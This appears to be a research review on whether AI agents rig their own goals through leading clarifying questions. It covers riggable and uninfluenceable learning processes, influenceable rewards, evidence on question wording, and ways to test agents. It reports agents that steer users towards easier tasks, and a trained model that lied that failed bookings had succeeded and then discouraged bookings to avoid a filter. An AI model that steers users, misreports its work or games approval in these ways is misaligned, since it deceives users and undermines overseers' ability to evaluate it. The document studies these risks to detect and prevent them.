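| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

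If the parents agree, asking either one reveals what both of them think. If each parent's answer is a separate coin toss, the choice of parent doesn't change the odds of either career, but it can change the outcome. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child becomes a banker by asking her and a doctor by asking him.

In the paper's notation, a history h is the full record of what the agent did and observed, and a reward function R gives every history a score. Each R therefore stands for a possible goal. The learning process ρ gives the probability of each goal after each history, so the average goal after h is

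e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

The agent chooses its actions by a policy π and has beliefs ξ about which environment it is in. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy, where the sum runs over complete histories. This must also hold from any point partway through. For the child in the last row of the table, the sum is the banker goal if the policy is to ask the mother and the doctor goal if it is to ask the father. In the other two rows it is an equal mix of the goals either way.

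The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns goals to environments μ so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent's actions affect only the last term, its updated belief about which environment it is in. No such rule exists when the parents' answers are separate coin tosses. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banking, whatever the father would have said, so η must assign banking to this environment. By the same reasoning, a child could hear "doctor" from the father, so η must also assign medicine to it, which is a contradiction.

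A blog post introducing the paper, *learning and manipulating learning*, bases unriggability on a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. Someone who updates their beliefs properly can't expect that looking at the evidence will push them in a particular direction. If an agent's goal depends on a coin that has already landed out of sight, looking at the coin leaves the odds at 50–50 on average. Asking a leading question is closer to turning the coin to heads, which does change the odds, than to looking at it.

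### Four runs in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues then model the child's problem on a grid of 12 squares. The money is one square north of the agent's starting point and the stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money scores 10 under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope scores 1 under the doctor goal, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits fixes its goal. If it visits neither, its goal stays an equal mix of the two.

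The agent learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct goal. They compared the standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is always what the mother would say, even if it never visits her.

| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own goal | True value | Counterfactual agent |
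|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two separate coin tosses | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first run, the agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway. Going to her and then to the money takes five moves, so it earns 10 − 5 × 0.1 = 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The agent makes the detour because banking becomes its goal only once her answer is in the history. Without that answer, its goal is still half medicine, so going straight to the money counts as only ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9.

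This is a self-answerable question with an unusual cause, because the agent already has the information and asks to get the answer on record. A shop agent might do the same if the simple export counts as correct only once the owner says "yes".

The run looks fairly harmless because the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the agent would still ask the mother and take the money, and its true reward would be −0.5. Going straight to the stethoscope would have given it 0.9.

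In the second run, both parents would say doctor, and the agent knows it. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three moves and earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the agent asks nobody, its goal remains an equal mix, and going straight to the money earns ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by that goal, so it does that. By the true goal the money is worth nothing, and the agent loses 0.1 for the move. This is under-asking, and better knowledge wouldn't fix it, since the agent avoids the question because it knows the answer.

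That result depends on the agent's goal when it doesn't ask. Armstrong and colleagues chose an equal mix as the most obvious default. If the default were the answer the agent expects, the agent would gain nothing by staying silent. HiL-Bench avoids the problem more simply by testing the agent's work against the same stored answers whether or not the agent asks.

The blog post describes a similar way to avoid an answer. An agent faces two guards, one of whom always tells the truth, and it must adopt a guard's answer once it is 99% sure that guard is truthful. If it is 98% sure and expects an answer it would find hard to satisfy, its best move is to stop investigating. If a shop agent had to build the filtered export once it was 95% sure the owner wanted it, the agent would have the same reason to stop investigating at 90%.

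The third run has no bias towards banking. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, and he is equally likely to give either answer. By its own goal, it expects (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2, compared with (9.5 + 0.5)/2 = 5.0 if it asked the mother. But the parents disagree half the time. The agent then fetches the wrong item and its true reward is −0.3, so the true average is

(9.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3)/4 = 2.45

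The agent saves two moves, worth 0.2, but loses more than half the reward it could have had. An office agent would make this mistake if it asked whichever colleague replied fastest and treated the reply as the decision of the person in charge.

One can work out all these values by hand, so the runs illustrate the definitions more than they test them. Each value also depends on someone's decision that the mother's answer is the one that counts.

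### What an unriggable process prevents, and what it allows

An agent with a riggable goal can do worse by every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, whichever career the child ends up with. The child who knows both answers still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking her scores lower than asking him under either goal (9 rather than 10 under the banker goal, and 0 rather than 1 under the doctor goal).

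Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that some other policy is guaranteed to score higher under every candidate goal. Their main theorem is that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its goals would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. Relabelling means swapping the goals for others while leaving the rule that chooses among them unchanged. The penalty for asking the mother is one example.

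One direction of the proof is fairly intuitive. If policy A is guaranteed to beat policy B under every goal, then for each goal we can pick a score that A always exceeds and B never reaches. If the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average goal and therefore to the same average of these scores. A's expected reward is above that average and B's is below it, so an agent that maximizes its reward won't choose B.

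The theorem implies that a riggable agent may behave well in a test only because its possible goals are about equally easy. If both careers gave a reward of 10, the child would gain nothing by choosing to ask the mother. Evaluators looking for leading questions should use tasks where one answer would save the agent a lot of work, as "all orders" does in the shop.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong, as the paper shows with a game of chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent normally gets a point for winning. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals assigned to the two sides. If it then plays white, it gets the point when white fails to win. Each goal has a 50% chance with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

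The same thing could hide steering from an evaluator who looks only at averages. Suppose half of the shop owners want the full export and half want the filtered one, and a confusing question leads each half to give the other's answer. The share who say "all orders" is still 50%, even though every owner gets the wrong export. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare each owner's answer with the export that owner wanted.

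Armstrong and colleagues also prove that any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, given a large enough set of possible environments. But the equivalent process may have very strange goals. When the parents' answers are separate coin tosses and both would say banker, the paper's construction gives the child a goal of 1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine. The child's behaviour doesn't change, so it still asks the nearer parent and loses half the reward.

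### Using the answer a neutral question would have received

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They explain it with three instructions about a goal in an envelope:

- Follow the goal that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. The agent can't influence it.
- Follow the goal that will be in this envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own, so this is highly riggable.
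- Follow the goal that would have been in this envelope in an hour if we had never switched you on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so reveals nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

The third instruction is the counterfactual remedy. The designer picks a default policy π₀, and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

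In the grid, the default is to walk east to the mother. For the shop agent, the default could be to ask the neutral question, "Should the export cover all orders, or only the filtered ones?" The agent may word its actual question differently, but the reply then counts only as evidence of how the owner would have answered the neutral one.

This removes most of what the agent gains from a leading question. Suppose again that 30% of owners want the filtered export and that leading wording makes 80% of those owners accept the full one. Then 94% of owners say "all orders", made up of the 70% who want the full export and 24% who want the filtered one. After hearing "Sure, fine", the agent should still see a 26% chance that this owner wanted the filter, compared with 30% before it asked, so it has learned very little from the reply.

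The calculation works only if the agent knows how strongly its wording sways people. A designer could estimate this by asking a simulated user both versions of a question, provided the simulated user responds to wording as people do. Only experiments with people can establish whether it does.

The paper also states a more basic limit, which is that a process people can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid that, designers would have to settle a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". That is awkward for an agent that asks clarifying questions because nobody fully specified its task.

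Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reach similar conclusions using causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Besides the counterfactual method, they analyse "direct learning", in which the user has a fixed intended goal and the agent treats each reply as evidence about it. Such an agent has reason to influence the replies only to make them more informative, so it should avoid leading questions, which make them less informative.

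The proof assumes that the user's replies don't change the rest of the environment, don't carry information about how the environment works, and don't directly affect the reward. The last assumption fails if the agent's reward depends on what the user said rather than what the user wanted.

Direct learning also needs a model of how people answer. The designer has to specify this model because the agent never observes the intended goal and so can't learn the model from data. If the model treats every "Sure, fine" as sincere, the agent has no reason to prefer neutral wording. Information is still useful to the agent, so it may press the user for too much. Everitt and colleagues' extreme example is an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. The everyday version would be over-asking, unless the reward also accounts for the user's time.

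An uninfluenceable goal also doesn't protect the person from manipulation. A commenter on the blog post imagines an agent with the fixed goal of making its human teacher smile as much as possible. Nothing the agent does can change that goal, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent would have a strong incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. An agent with the fixed goal of getting a satisfied reply could likewise manipulate the owner's expectations without doing any work on the export.

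### Doubts about a single true preference

The counterfactual remedy assumes that the answer to the neutral question is the one that should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question whether any such choice works in general. In their model, a person's way of judging outcomes can change over time, and the AI can help to change it. They compare eight rules for deciding which version of the person the AI should serve. Four of them bear directly on clarifying questions:

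| Whose judgment counts | What this means in the shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the end | The owner rates the export after the conversation | The agent can gain by changing the owner's mind |
| The person at the start | The agent serves the wish the owner had before any question | It can ignore a sincere change of mind |
| The person as they would have been without the AI | The agent serves the wish the owner would have had with no agent present | It gives no credit for helping the owner think of something better |
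| Every version the person could become | The agent acts only if all of them prefer the result to no action at all | Often, doing nothing is the only choice that passes |

Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment doesn't solve the problem either. In one example, a user called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one he sees scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. An AI that adds up these scores over more than two steps gets the highest total by converting him.

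Serving the person as they were at the start can fail in less obvious ways. Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this wish encourages him until he becomes one, then pushes him to continue even though he now hates it. So the rule doesn't even prevent the assistant from changing what he wants.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They also show that the same equations can describe both a harmful change and a welcome one, so no one can tell from the mathematics alone which version of a person is the right one. People manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of this, which gives the researchers some hope that AI systems can too. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume the AI already knows how a person's preferences change. They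 argue this strengthens their case, since the difficulty remains even with perfect information.

The third rule in the table, which is closely related to the counterfactual remedy, can ignore what a user learns from a good clarifying question. Suppose the agent asks, "The filter hides cancelled orders. Does your accountant need those?" The owner hadn't thought of it and now wants a full export. An agent that acts on what the owner would have wanted without the conversation would still build the filtered one. Everitt and colleagues also note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update that wouldn't have occurred under the default policy.

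The designer can avoid this by making the informative question the default, but then has to decide which facts a fair question includes. I expect most designers would include the cancelled orders and leave out "filtering would add complexity", though both statements are true and both change the answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) looks at people whose moral judgments shift over time, and suggests counting a change when it comes from thinking the matter through. That rule seems right for the owner who learns about the cancelled orders, but it requires knowing why someone changed their mind, which may not be clear from a log of the conversation.

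Another option is to limit influence without deciding which preference is correct. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares how a person's preferences develop under the AI with how they would develop under a baseline, and limits the difference, both at each step and in total. In the shop, the leading question raises the share of owners who say "all orders" from 70% to 94%, so a limit of 5 percentage points would rule it out. The same limit might also rule out the question about cancelled orders if that question changed many owners' minds.

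### When the model applies to a language-model agent

The parent example applies to a language-model agent only if its reward depends on the goal as the user states it after the question. To see how much this matters, suppose the shop agent builds a working full export 95% of the time but a working filtered one only 70% of the time. As before, 70% of owners want the full export, and the leading question sways 80% of the rest. A designer could check the finished export against what the owner originally wanted or against what the owner agreed to:

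| Question | Success by the original wish | Success by the stated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Leading | 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.70 = 70.7% | 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.70 = 93.5% |

The leading question lowers the agent's success rate by about 17 points if success means fulfilling the original wish, but raises it by 6 points if success means achieving the stated goal. Training that rewards achieving the stated goal will therefore favour the leading question.

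HiL-Bench and CIGAsk are safe by this standard because their task rewards are uninfluenceable in the paper's sense, with the correct answer fixed before the agent asks anything. Training on real users' final ratings does not meet the standard. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots from human feedback to the rule that serves the person at the end, because people judge the responses after reading them. They argue that without special precautions, such training may lead a model to win approval by flattery or by hiding information. They cite sycophancy, the documented tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, as consistent with this prediction. Sycophancy is indirect evidence about clarifying questions, since a sycophantic model adapts to the user's opinion, while a leading question steers the user towards an answer that is convenient for the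 agent.

The agent's choice of question must also be able to change the answer, and some answers must be easier for the agent to satisfy than others. Training must then link the question to the later result. A designer could break that link by rewarding each message only for its immediate effect. But a clarifying question is useful only because of what the agent does afterwards, so the agent would also lose its reason to ask good ones. Carroll and colleagues add that even an AI rewarded only for immediate effects can gain from some kinds of influence, such as clickbait that gets a click now but loses the user's trust later.

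The child in the paper knows the parents' answers and plans accordingly, but a language model could learn to ask leading questions without planning to. If higher rewards follow leading questions, reinforcement learning makes those questions more likely, whether or not the model represents the owner's wishes. Armstrong and colleagues describe an extreme case where an algorithm earns reward when a user enters the correct secret password. It is supposed to ask for the password, but it earns more reward by revealing the password in the question.

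## Does wording change the answer? Evidence on leading questions and how to test for them

An agent can gain from a leading question only if people's answers depend on how it asks. Experiments show that wording can change answers, though the effect is often small and sometimes in an unintended direction. There is almost no direct evidence on whether language-model agents word their questions to get easier work.

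### How far wording moves an answer

In the classic experiment, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, changing only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other guessed about 40 miles per hour on average, while those who read "contacted" guessed about 32. In a second experiment, they asked students a week later whether they had seen broken glass in the film. There was none, but 16 of the 50 students who had read "smashed" remembered some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit". Agents also ask about past events, such as how a bug first appeared, and their wording may influence the answers in the same way.

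Most clarifying questions, though, are about what someone prefers, not what they remember. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested questions about preferences in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments. The researchers tried to write questions that would push people to judge in the way their training method assumes.

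Participants learned a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, loses points for each move and gains points for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. The scoring rules were the same for everyone, and only the question differed. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?"

| Question | What it was meant to favour | Choices that fit, neutral question | Choices that fit, this question |
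|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | The route that collects more points | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | The route closer to the best possible play | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The first question changed choices by about 10 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. The second made no real difference, although the paper's summary table lists a trend in the intended direction. People already tended to judge routes by the quality of the decisions, so the second question had less room to change their choices.

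Only nine people answered each version, and each supplied about 50 of its more than 430 usable choices. The significance tests treat those choices as independent observations, but a couple of unusual participants could account for part of the difference.

It's also debatable whether the first question is leading, since someone who is asked about immediate outcomes and judges by them has answered the question asked. But an agent could steer a user this way. If the shop agent asks, "Which export would be simpler to maintain?", the owner may truthfully say the full one, and the agent can then treat that answer as a decision about which export to build.

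A follow-up with ten people per question shows that a question's effect on answers is hard to predict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place and asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would give more weight to where a route left the vehicle. Answers didn't shift significantly in that direction, but there was a significant, unintended shift towards judging the quality of the decisions. An evaluator who judges an agent's question to be neutral just by reading it could easily be wrong.

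Information shown beside the options had a larger effect than wording. In another experiment, with about 40 people per group, the researchers displayed each route's points next to it without telling anyone to use them. The share of choices favouring the higher-scoring route rose from 48.6% to 75.3%. The shop agent could do something similar by writing "10 minutes" beside the full export and "1 hour" beside the filtered one. The figures might be correct and useful, but they would still push the owner towards the full export if the agent didn't also say what each version is good for.

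Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used in RLHF don't reflect settled preferences. They asked 15 people to rate two pairs of items on a 100-point scale, where the items in each pair differed only in wording. The average shift was 17.7 points, but it was significant for only one pair. They also report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These numbers don't fit together well. If the other 13 had moved by 10 points each, those two would have had to move by nearly 70. The survey is too small and unclear to be strong evidence.

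Their analysis of existing data is more useful. In one dataset, about 100 people had rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Two requests for the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor, worded with different technical terms, got average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. For two versions of a question about software security, the averages differed by only 1.1 points, yet 22% of the raters gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart.

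The wording of the security question may have pushed different people in opposite directions, or these people may rate inconsistently. In another dataset, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. So a test of wording should also ask some people the same question twice without rewording it, to measure how much their answers vary when the wording stays the same.

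### What agents are known to do

Agents have plenty of control over the choices they offer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude can include a list of options with a clarifying question, and the application sends back the label of the option the user selected. Under Claude Code's instructions, which appear in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), the model should put an option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to the label.

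Listing a recommended option first is fairly ordinary design. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises developers to put the most likely option first and sometimes to preselect it, so that people don't have to read the whole list. An evaluator therefore can't treat a recommended option at the top as proof of steering. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes an agent that helps people choose among items on a screen, takes a more cautious approach. The agent's instructions forbid it to "turn a tie into an unrequested recommendation".

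No published experiment seems to have measured whether language-model agents use option order, a "recommended" label or a narrowed scope to move users towards easier tasks. Even the effect of the format on users is unclear. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024), writing about spoken search, suggest that the arrangement of clarifying options may reinforce what users already believe, and call this a challenge that researchers haven't fully explored. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because hardly any researchers seem to have looked for these effects.

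The nearest case is an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the approval of simulated users. In one group of tasks, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give poor feedback if the model mentioned the error.

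The model learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded. It also sometimes asked the user for more information, as if it had never tried to book. This clarifying question served only to avoid giving bad news, and an evaluator would have to see the failed tool call to realise that it was pointless.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter caught the lies more easily than the discouragement, so discouraging users became the better way to earn approval.

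In this experiment, a model learned to steer users away from a task by asking a question. The model couldn't do the task at all, which gave it a stronger reason to steer than a difficult task would have. The users were also simulated, and the designers set up the feedback so that honesty earned less approval. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how common it is among the agents people use.

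### Scoring the goal the user held before the question

In the export example, a leading question raised the agent's score only if the designer scored the agent against the goal the owner agreed to. Rounder numbers make it easier to see why. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at an easy task and 40% of the time at a hard one. If it asks a neutral question, 40% of users choose the easy task, which they already wanted. A leading question raises that share to 80%.

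| What counts as success | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task the user agreed to | 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.60 | 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80 |
| Completing the task the user wanted beforehand | 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.60 | 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.44 |

The difference comes from the 40% of users who wanted the hard task and agreed to the easy one. If the designer scores the stated task, the agent has a 90% chance of success with each of them instead of 40%. If the designer scores the goal these users had before the question, the agent fails with all of them, however well it does the easy task.

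If a leading question sways a share s of all users, the two scores change by

stated task: +s × (0.90 − 0.40)

goal held beforehand: −s × 0.40

When s is 0.40, these equal the gain of 0.20 and the loss of 0.16 in the table. The signs are the same for any s above zero. Even if leading questions sway only one user in a hundred, scoring the stated task rewards those questions and scoring the earlier goal penalizes them. So a designer can get the direction of the incentive right without knowing how suggestible people are.

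If an agent is scored on the task as the user states it, the agent can rig its own goal by asking questions that change what the user says. The remedy is to score the work against a hidden goal set before the agent asks anything, as HiL-Bench and CIGAsk do. This is easy with a simulated user because the designer writes the goal.

Testing for the effect of leading questions is harder with people. An experimenter can assign each participant a goal, but people may give up an assigned goal more readily than one they care about. Alternatively, participants can write down what they want before they meet the agent. Writing it down might make them more resistant to a leading question, so some participants should skip this step to let the experimenter check whether their answers shift more than those of the participants who wrote.

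### Swapping the order, the wording and the effort

The simplest way to find out whether an existing agent steers people's answers is a paired test. The evaluator randomly assigns people to either the agent's question or a second version that differs in one respect, then compares their answers.

To test option order, the company lists the same options in reverse in the second version. If 60% of people choose the full export when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, putting it first raises its share by 15 percentage points. A company could also shuffle the options for every user. People would still favour whatever came first, but the agent would no longer decide which option got that advantage. However, users would lose the convenience of having the most likely answer at the top.

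To test wording, the evaluator compares answers to the agent's question with answers to a neutral rewrite. Smaller effects take more people to detect. If the share of people giving a particular answer shifts from 40% to 80%, about 20 people per version would usually reveal the difference at the common 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a shift from 40% to 50% equally reliably would take nearly 400 per version.

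A test like this can miss an agent that leads only the users who are easy to lead. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues made 2% of the simulated users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. If an agent got 2% of users to choose the easy task, and 60% of those had wanted the hard one, the share choosing the easy task would rise only from 40% to 41.2%. Detecting that rise would take about 26,000 people per version.

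The evaluator can instead vary the user's profile and compare the questions the agent asks. The same request might come once from a confident user and once from someone who seems to rely on the agent for every decision. If only the second user gets a loaded question, the agent is targeting people who seem dependent on it. This test doesn't require recruiting anyone to answer the questions.

A paired test can also show whether the agent tends to recommend the option that takes it less work. The evaluator changes how hard the options are for the agent and keeps the user's needs the same. For example, one copy of the shop's code already has a working filter function, which makes the filtered export easy to build, and the other copy lacks it. Suppose the agent recommends the full export in 35% of runs with the first copy and 75% with the second. The owner wants the same thing in both cases, so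 the 40-point difference comes from the difficulty of the work.

Part of that difference may be reasonable, because harder work makes the owner wait and is more likely to contain bugs. The evaluator can reduce this problem by telling the agent that the owner is away until Monday and won't pay for the extra time. The evaluator can also choose options that the agent can complete reliably in both copies, even though one takes many more steps. If the recommendation still changes with the effort required, it's hard to explain as concern for the owner.

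This is probably the most useful test for spotting self-serving recommendations, since it needs no human participants and an evaluator can run it thousands of times. But it shows only what the agent recommends, not whether people follow its advice.

### Simulated users and suggestible people

With simulated users whose goals are fixed, the agent in the worked example would score 0.60 with either question, so it would have no incentive to ask the leading one. But tests with such users can't measure the effect of wording, because a paired test would find no difference between even the most neutral question and the most loaded one, however much the wording affects real people.

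As with CIGAsk, a designer could penalize leading questions by making simulated users open to persuasion and recording their original goals. But the designer, or the tendencies of the model playing the user, would determine which phrases persuade the simulated users and how strongly.

Those habits can differ from people's. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compared people with language models playing the user. The models almost always gave positive feedback and tended to promise to follow the assistant's suggestions, while people were significantly less likely to do so. A simulated user without firm instructions may therefore agree with any suggestion, whatever the wording. An agent trained with it could learn to avoid phrases that sway the model but keep using ones that sway people. To prevent this, the designer could test pairs of questions on people, then adjust the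 simulated user until its answers shift about as much as theirs.

Fixed goals are also a poor model of users who haven't made up their minds. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help users form preferences as well as elicit the ones they already have. In its shopping test, the agent can ask up to 20 clarifying questions and search the catalogue for real products to discuss, on the theory that users reason better about real products than about general questions. If someone has no view on waterproof zips until the agent shows them a jacket with one, there is no earlier preference to score the agent against.

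One solution is to score only the parts of a goal that stay the same under several neutral wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this stability as a sign of a genuine preference. An agent could also offer "I don't mind" as an option. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which answers shifted dramatically once people could say "I don't know", which suggests that many had been giving opinions they didn't hold. If the shop owner picks "I don't mind", the agent can build the simpler export without persuading anyone.

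### When a recommendation is good advice

Some steering is good advice. An agent that will probably fail at the hard task should warn the user, who may then sensibly choose the easy one. Hidden-goal scoring has the same weakness as the counterfactual remedy, because it counts every switch as a failure, even when the user has a good reason.

Suppose the hard task is worth 1 to a user if it works and the easy task is worth v. Their expected values are 0.40 and 0.90v, so switching to the easy task is better if v is more than about 0.44. An owner who wants the filtered export but can quickly delete the extra rows might value the full export at 0.6. Its expected value is then 0.54, so the agent should recommend it. An owner who would have to sort through thousands of rows by hand might value it at only 0.2, for an expected value of 0.18, and should stay with the filtered export.

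An agent is advising rather than steering when it discloses its reasons and describes the alternative fairly. The shop agent's original question does neither. It calls the full export "simple and reliable" and warns that filtering "would add complexity", without explaining that the complexity is mainly the agent's problem or that the full export will include rows the owner doesn't want.

A better version would read, "I suggest the full export. I can build it in ten minutes and I'm confident it will work. The filtered one would save you from deleting rows yourself, but it would take about an hour and I might not get it right the first time. Which would you prefer?" This also favours the full export, and it may persuade just as many people. But unlike a "(Recommended)" label with no explanation, it describes the trade-off, so an owner who doesn't mind waiting an hour can say so.

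The stated reason also has to be the real one. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful behaviour as good for the user. The researchers judged this from examples and warn that written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model. Still, an agent could sincerely explain that a full export is better for the owner's staff when training has taught it to prefer easy work. The effort test can expose this, because if the recommendation changes when only the code changes, the staff's needs can't be the whole reason.

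Training could also reward good advice if the hidden goal gave each outcome a value instead of naming one right answer. The simulated user would choose after hearing the agent's estimate of its chances, and the reward would be the value of what the user got. With the first owner, the agent would earn an average of 0.54 for recommending the full export and 0.40 for building the filtered one. With the second, it would earn 0.18 for recommending the full export and still earn 0.40 for building the filtered one, so it would do best by finding out how much the extra rows matter before recommending anything.

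## An experiment with 180 people: answering questions and checking less

Even a fair, neutral question can make people check what follows less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people who answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation spent less time reviewing it and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a stated requirement. They were also more satisfied with the assistant, which is a problem for anyone who trains assistants on user satisfaction.

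### A smart lock with a one-week deadline

The researchers split 180 people into two groups of 90. Each person worked through three of six everyday scenarios, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Every scenario had three parts, and the assistant's recommendation covered each in a paragraph. One group got the recommendation straight away, while the other first answered multiple-choice questions about two of the three parts.

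In one scenario, the participant has to choose a smart lock, get it installed and arrange access for a neighbour who is looking after the cat. The lock must have a keypad and be installed within a week, and the neighbour must be able to get in for all eleven daily visits. The assistant might ask whether the participant would rather install the lock themselves or pay someone to do it.

If the participant chooses to install it, the recommendation includes a paragraph about doing it yourself for $0. In the correct version, the work can be finished within five days. In the flawed version, the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive, so the plan matches the participant's answer but misses the deadline.

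Everyone got one correct recommendation and two flawed ones. For people who answered questions, one flaw was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't asked about. Each of the 18 flaws appeared equally often in both kinds of part, so the comparison doesn't depend on some flaws being easier to spot.

The requirements stayed on the screen beside the chat, and participants were instructed to check each recommendation against them. Participants then either marked paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant about them, or said they would use the recommendation as it was.

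### Less time, more acceptance

| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | Yes |
| Recommendations where the person opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| All recommendations accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% | Yes |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
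| Flawed paragraphs kept | 57% | 66% | No |
| Flaws named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Flaws people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt need to double-check, from 1 to 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups.

The shorter review time may reflect faster reading as well as carelessness. People had already started thinking about the options while answering questions, but that time wasn't counted because the clock started when the recommendation arrived. Zheng and colleagues accept that familiarity could explain part of the difference, but point out that it wouldn't explain why people felt less need to double-check.

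Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations, which is a benefit, and by 13 points for flawed ones. So the questions didn't make people noticeably worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

The rise from 39% to 52% is also weaker evidence of missed errors than it looks. A participant could reject a flawed recommendation because they disliked another paragraph, without noticing the flaw. Participants asked for a different option on grounds of taste for 11% of all recommendations when the assistant had asked questions, compared with 19% when it hadn't, so some of the extra acceptance probably came from fewer complaints about taste.

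Three measures in the table show more directly whether people caught the flaw: whether they kept the flawed paragraph, named the flaw, or later said they had noticed it. All three suggest that people missed more errors after answering questions, but none of the differences is significant. With 90 people in each group, the experiment could easily fail to detect a real difference of 8 to 10 points. The comparison between groups therefore shows that people who answered questions reviewed for less time and accepted more, but it is unclear how many more errors they missed.

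### Flaws in the matters the assistant asked about

The clearer evidence comes from comparing the two kinds of flaw within the group that answered questions.

| Measure | No questions | Questions, flaw in the part not asked about | Questions, flaw in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Flawed paragraphs kept | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Flaws named in a written request | 38% | 37% | 23% |
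| Flaws people later said they had noticed | 50% | 43% | 37% |

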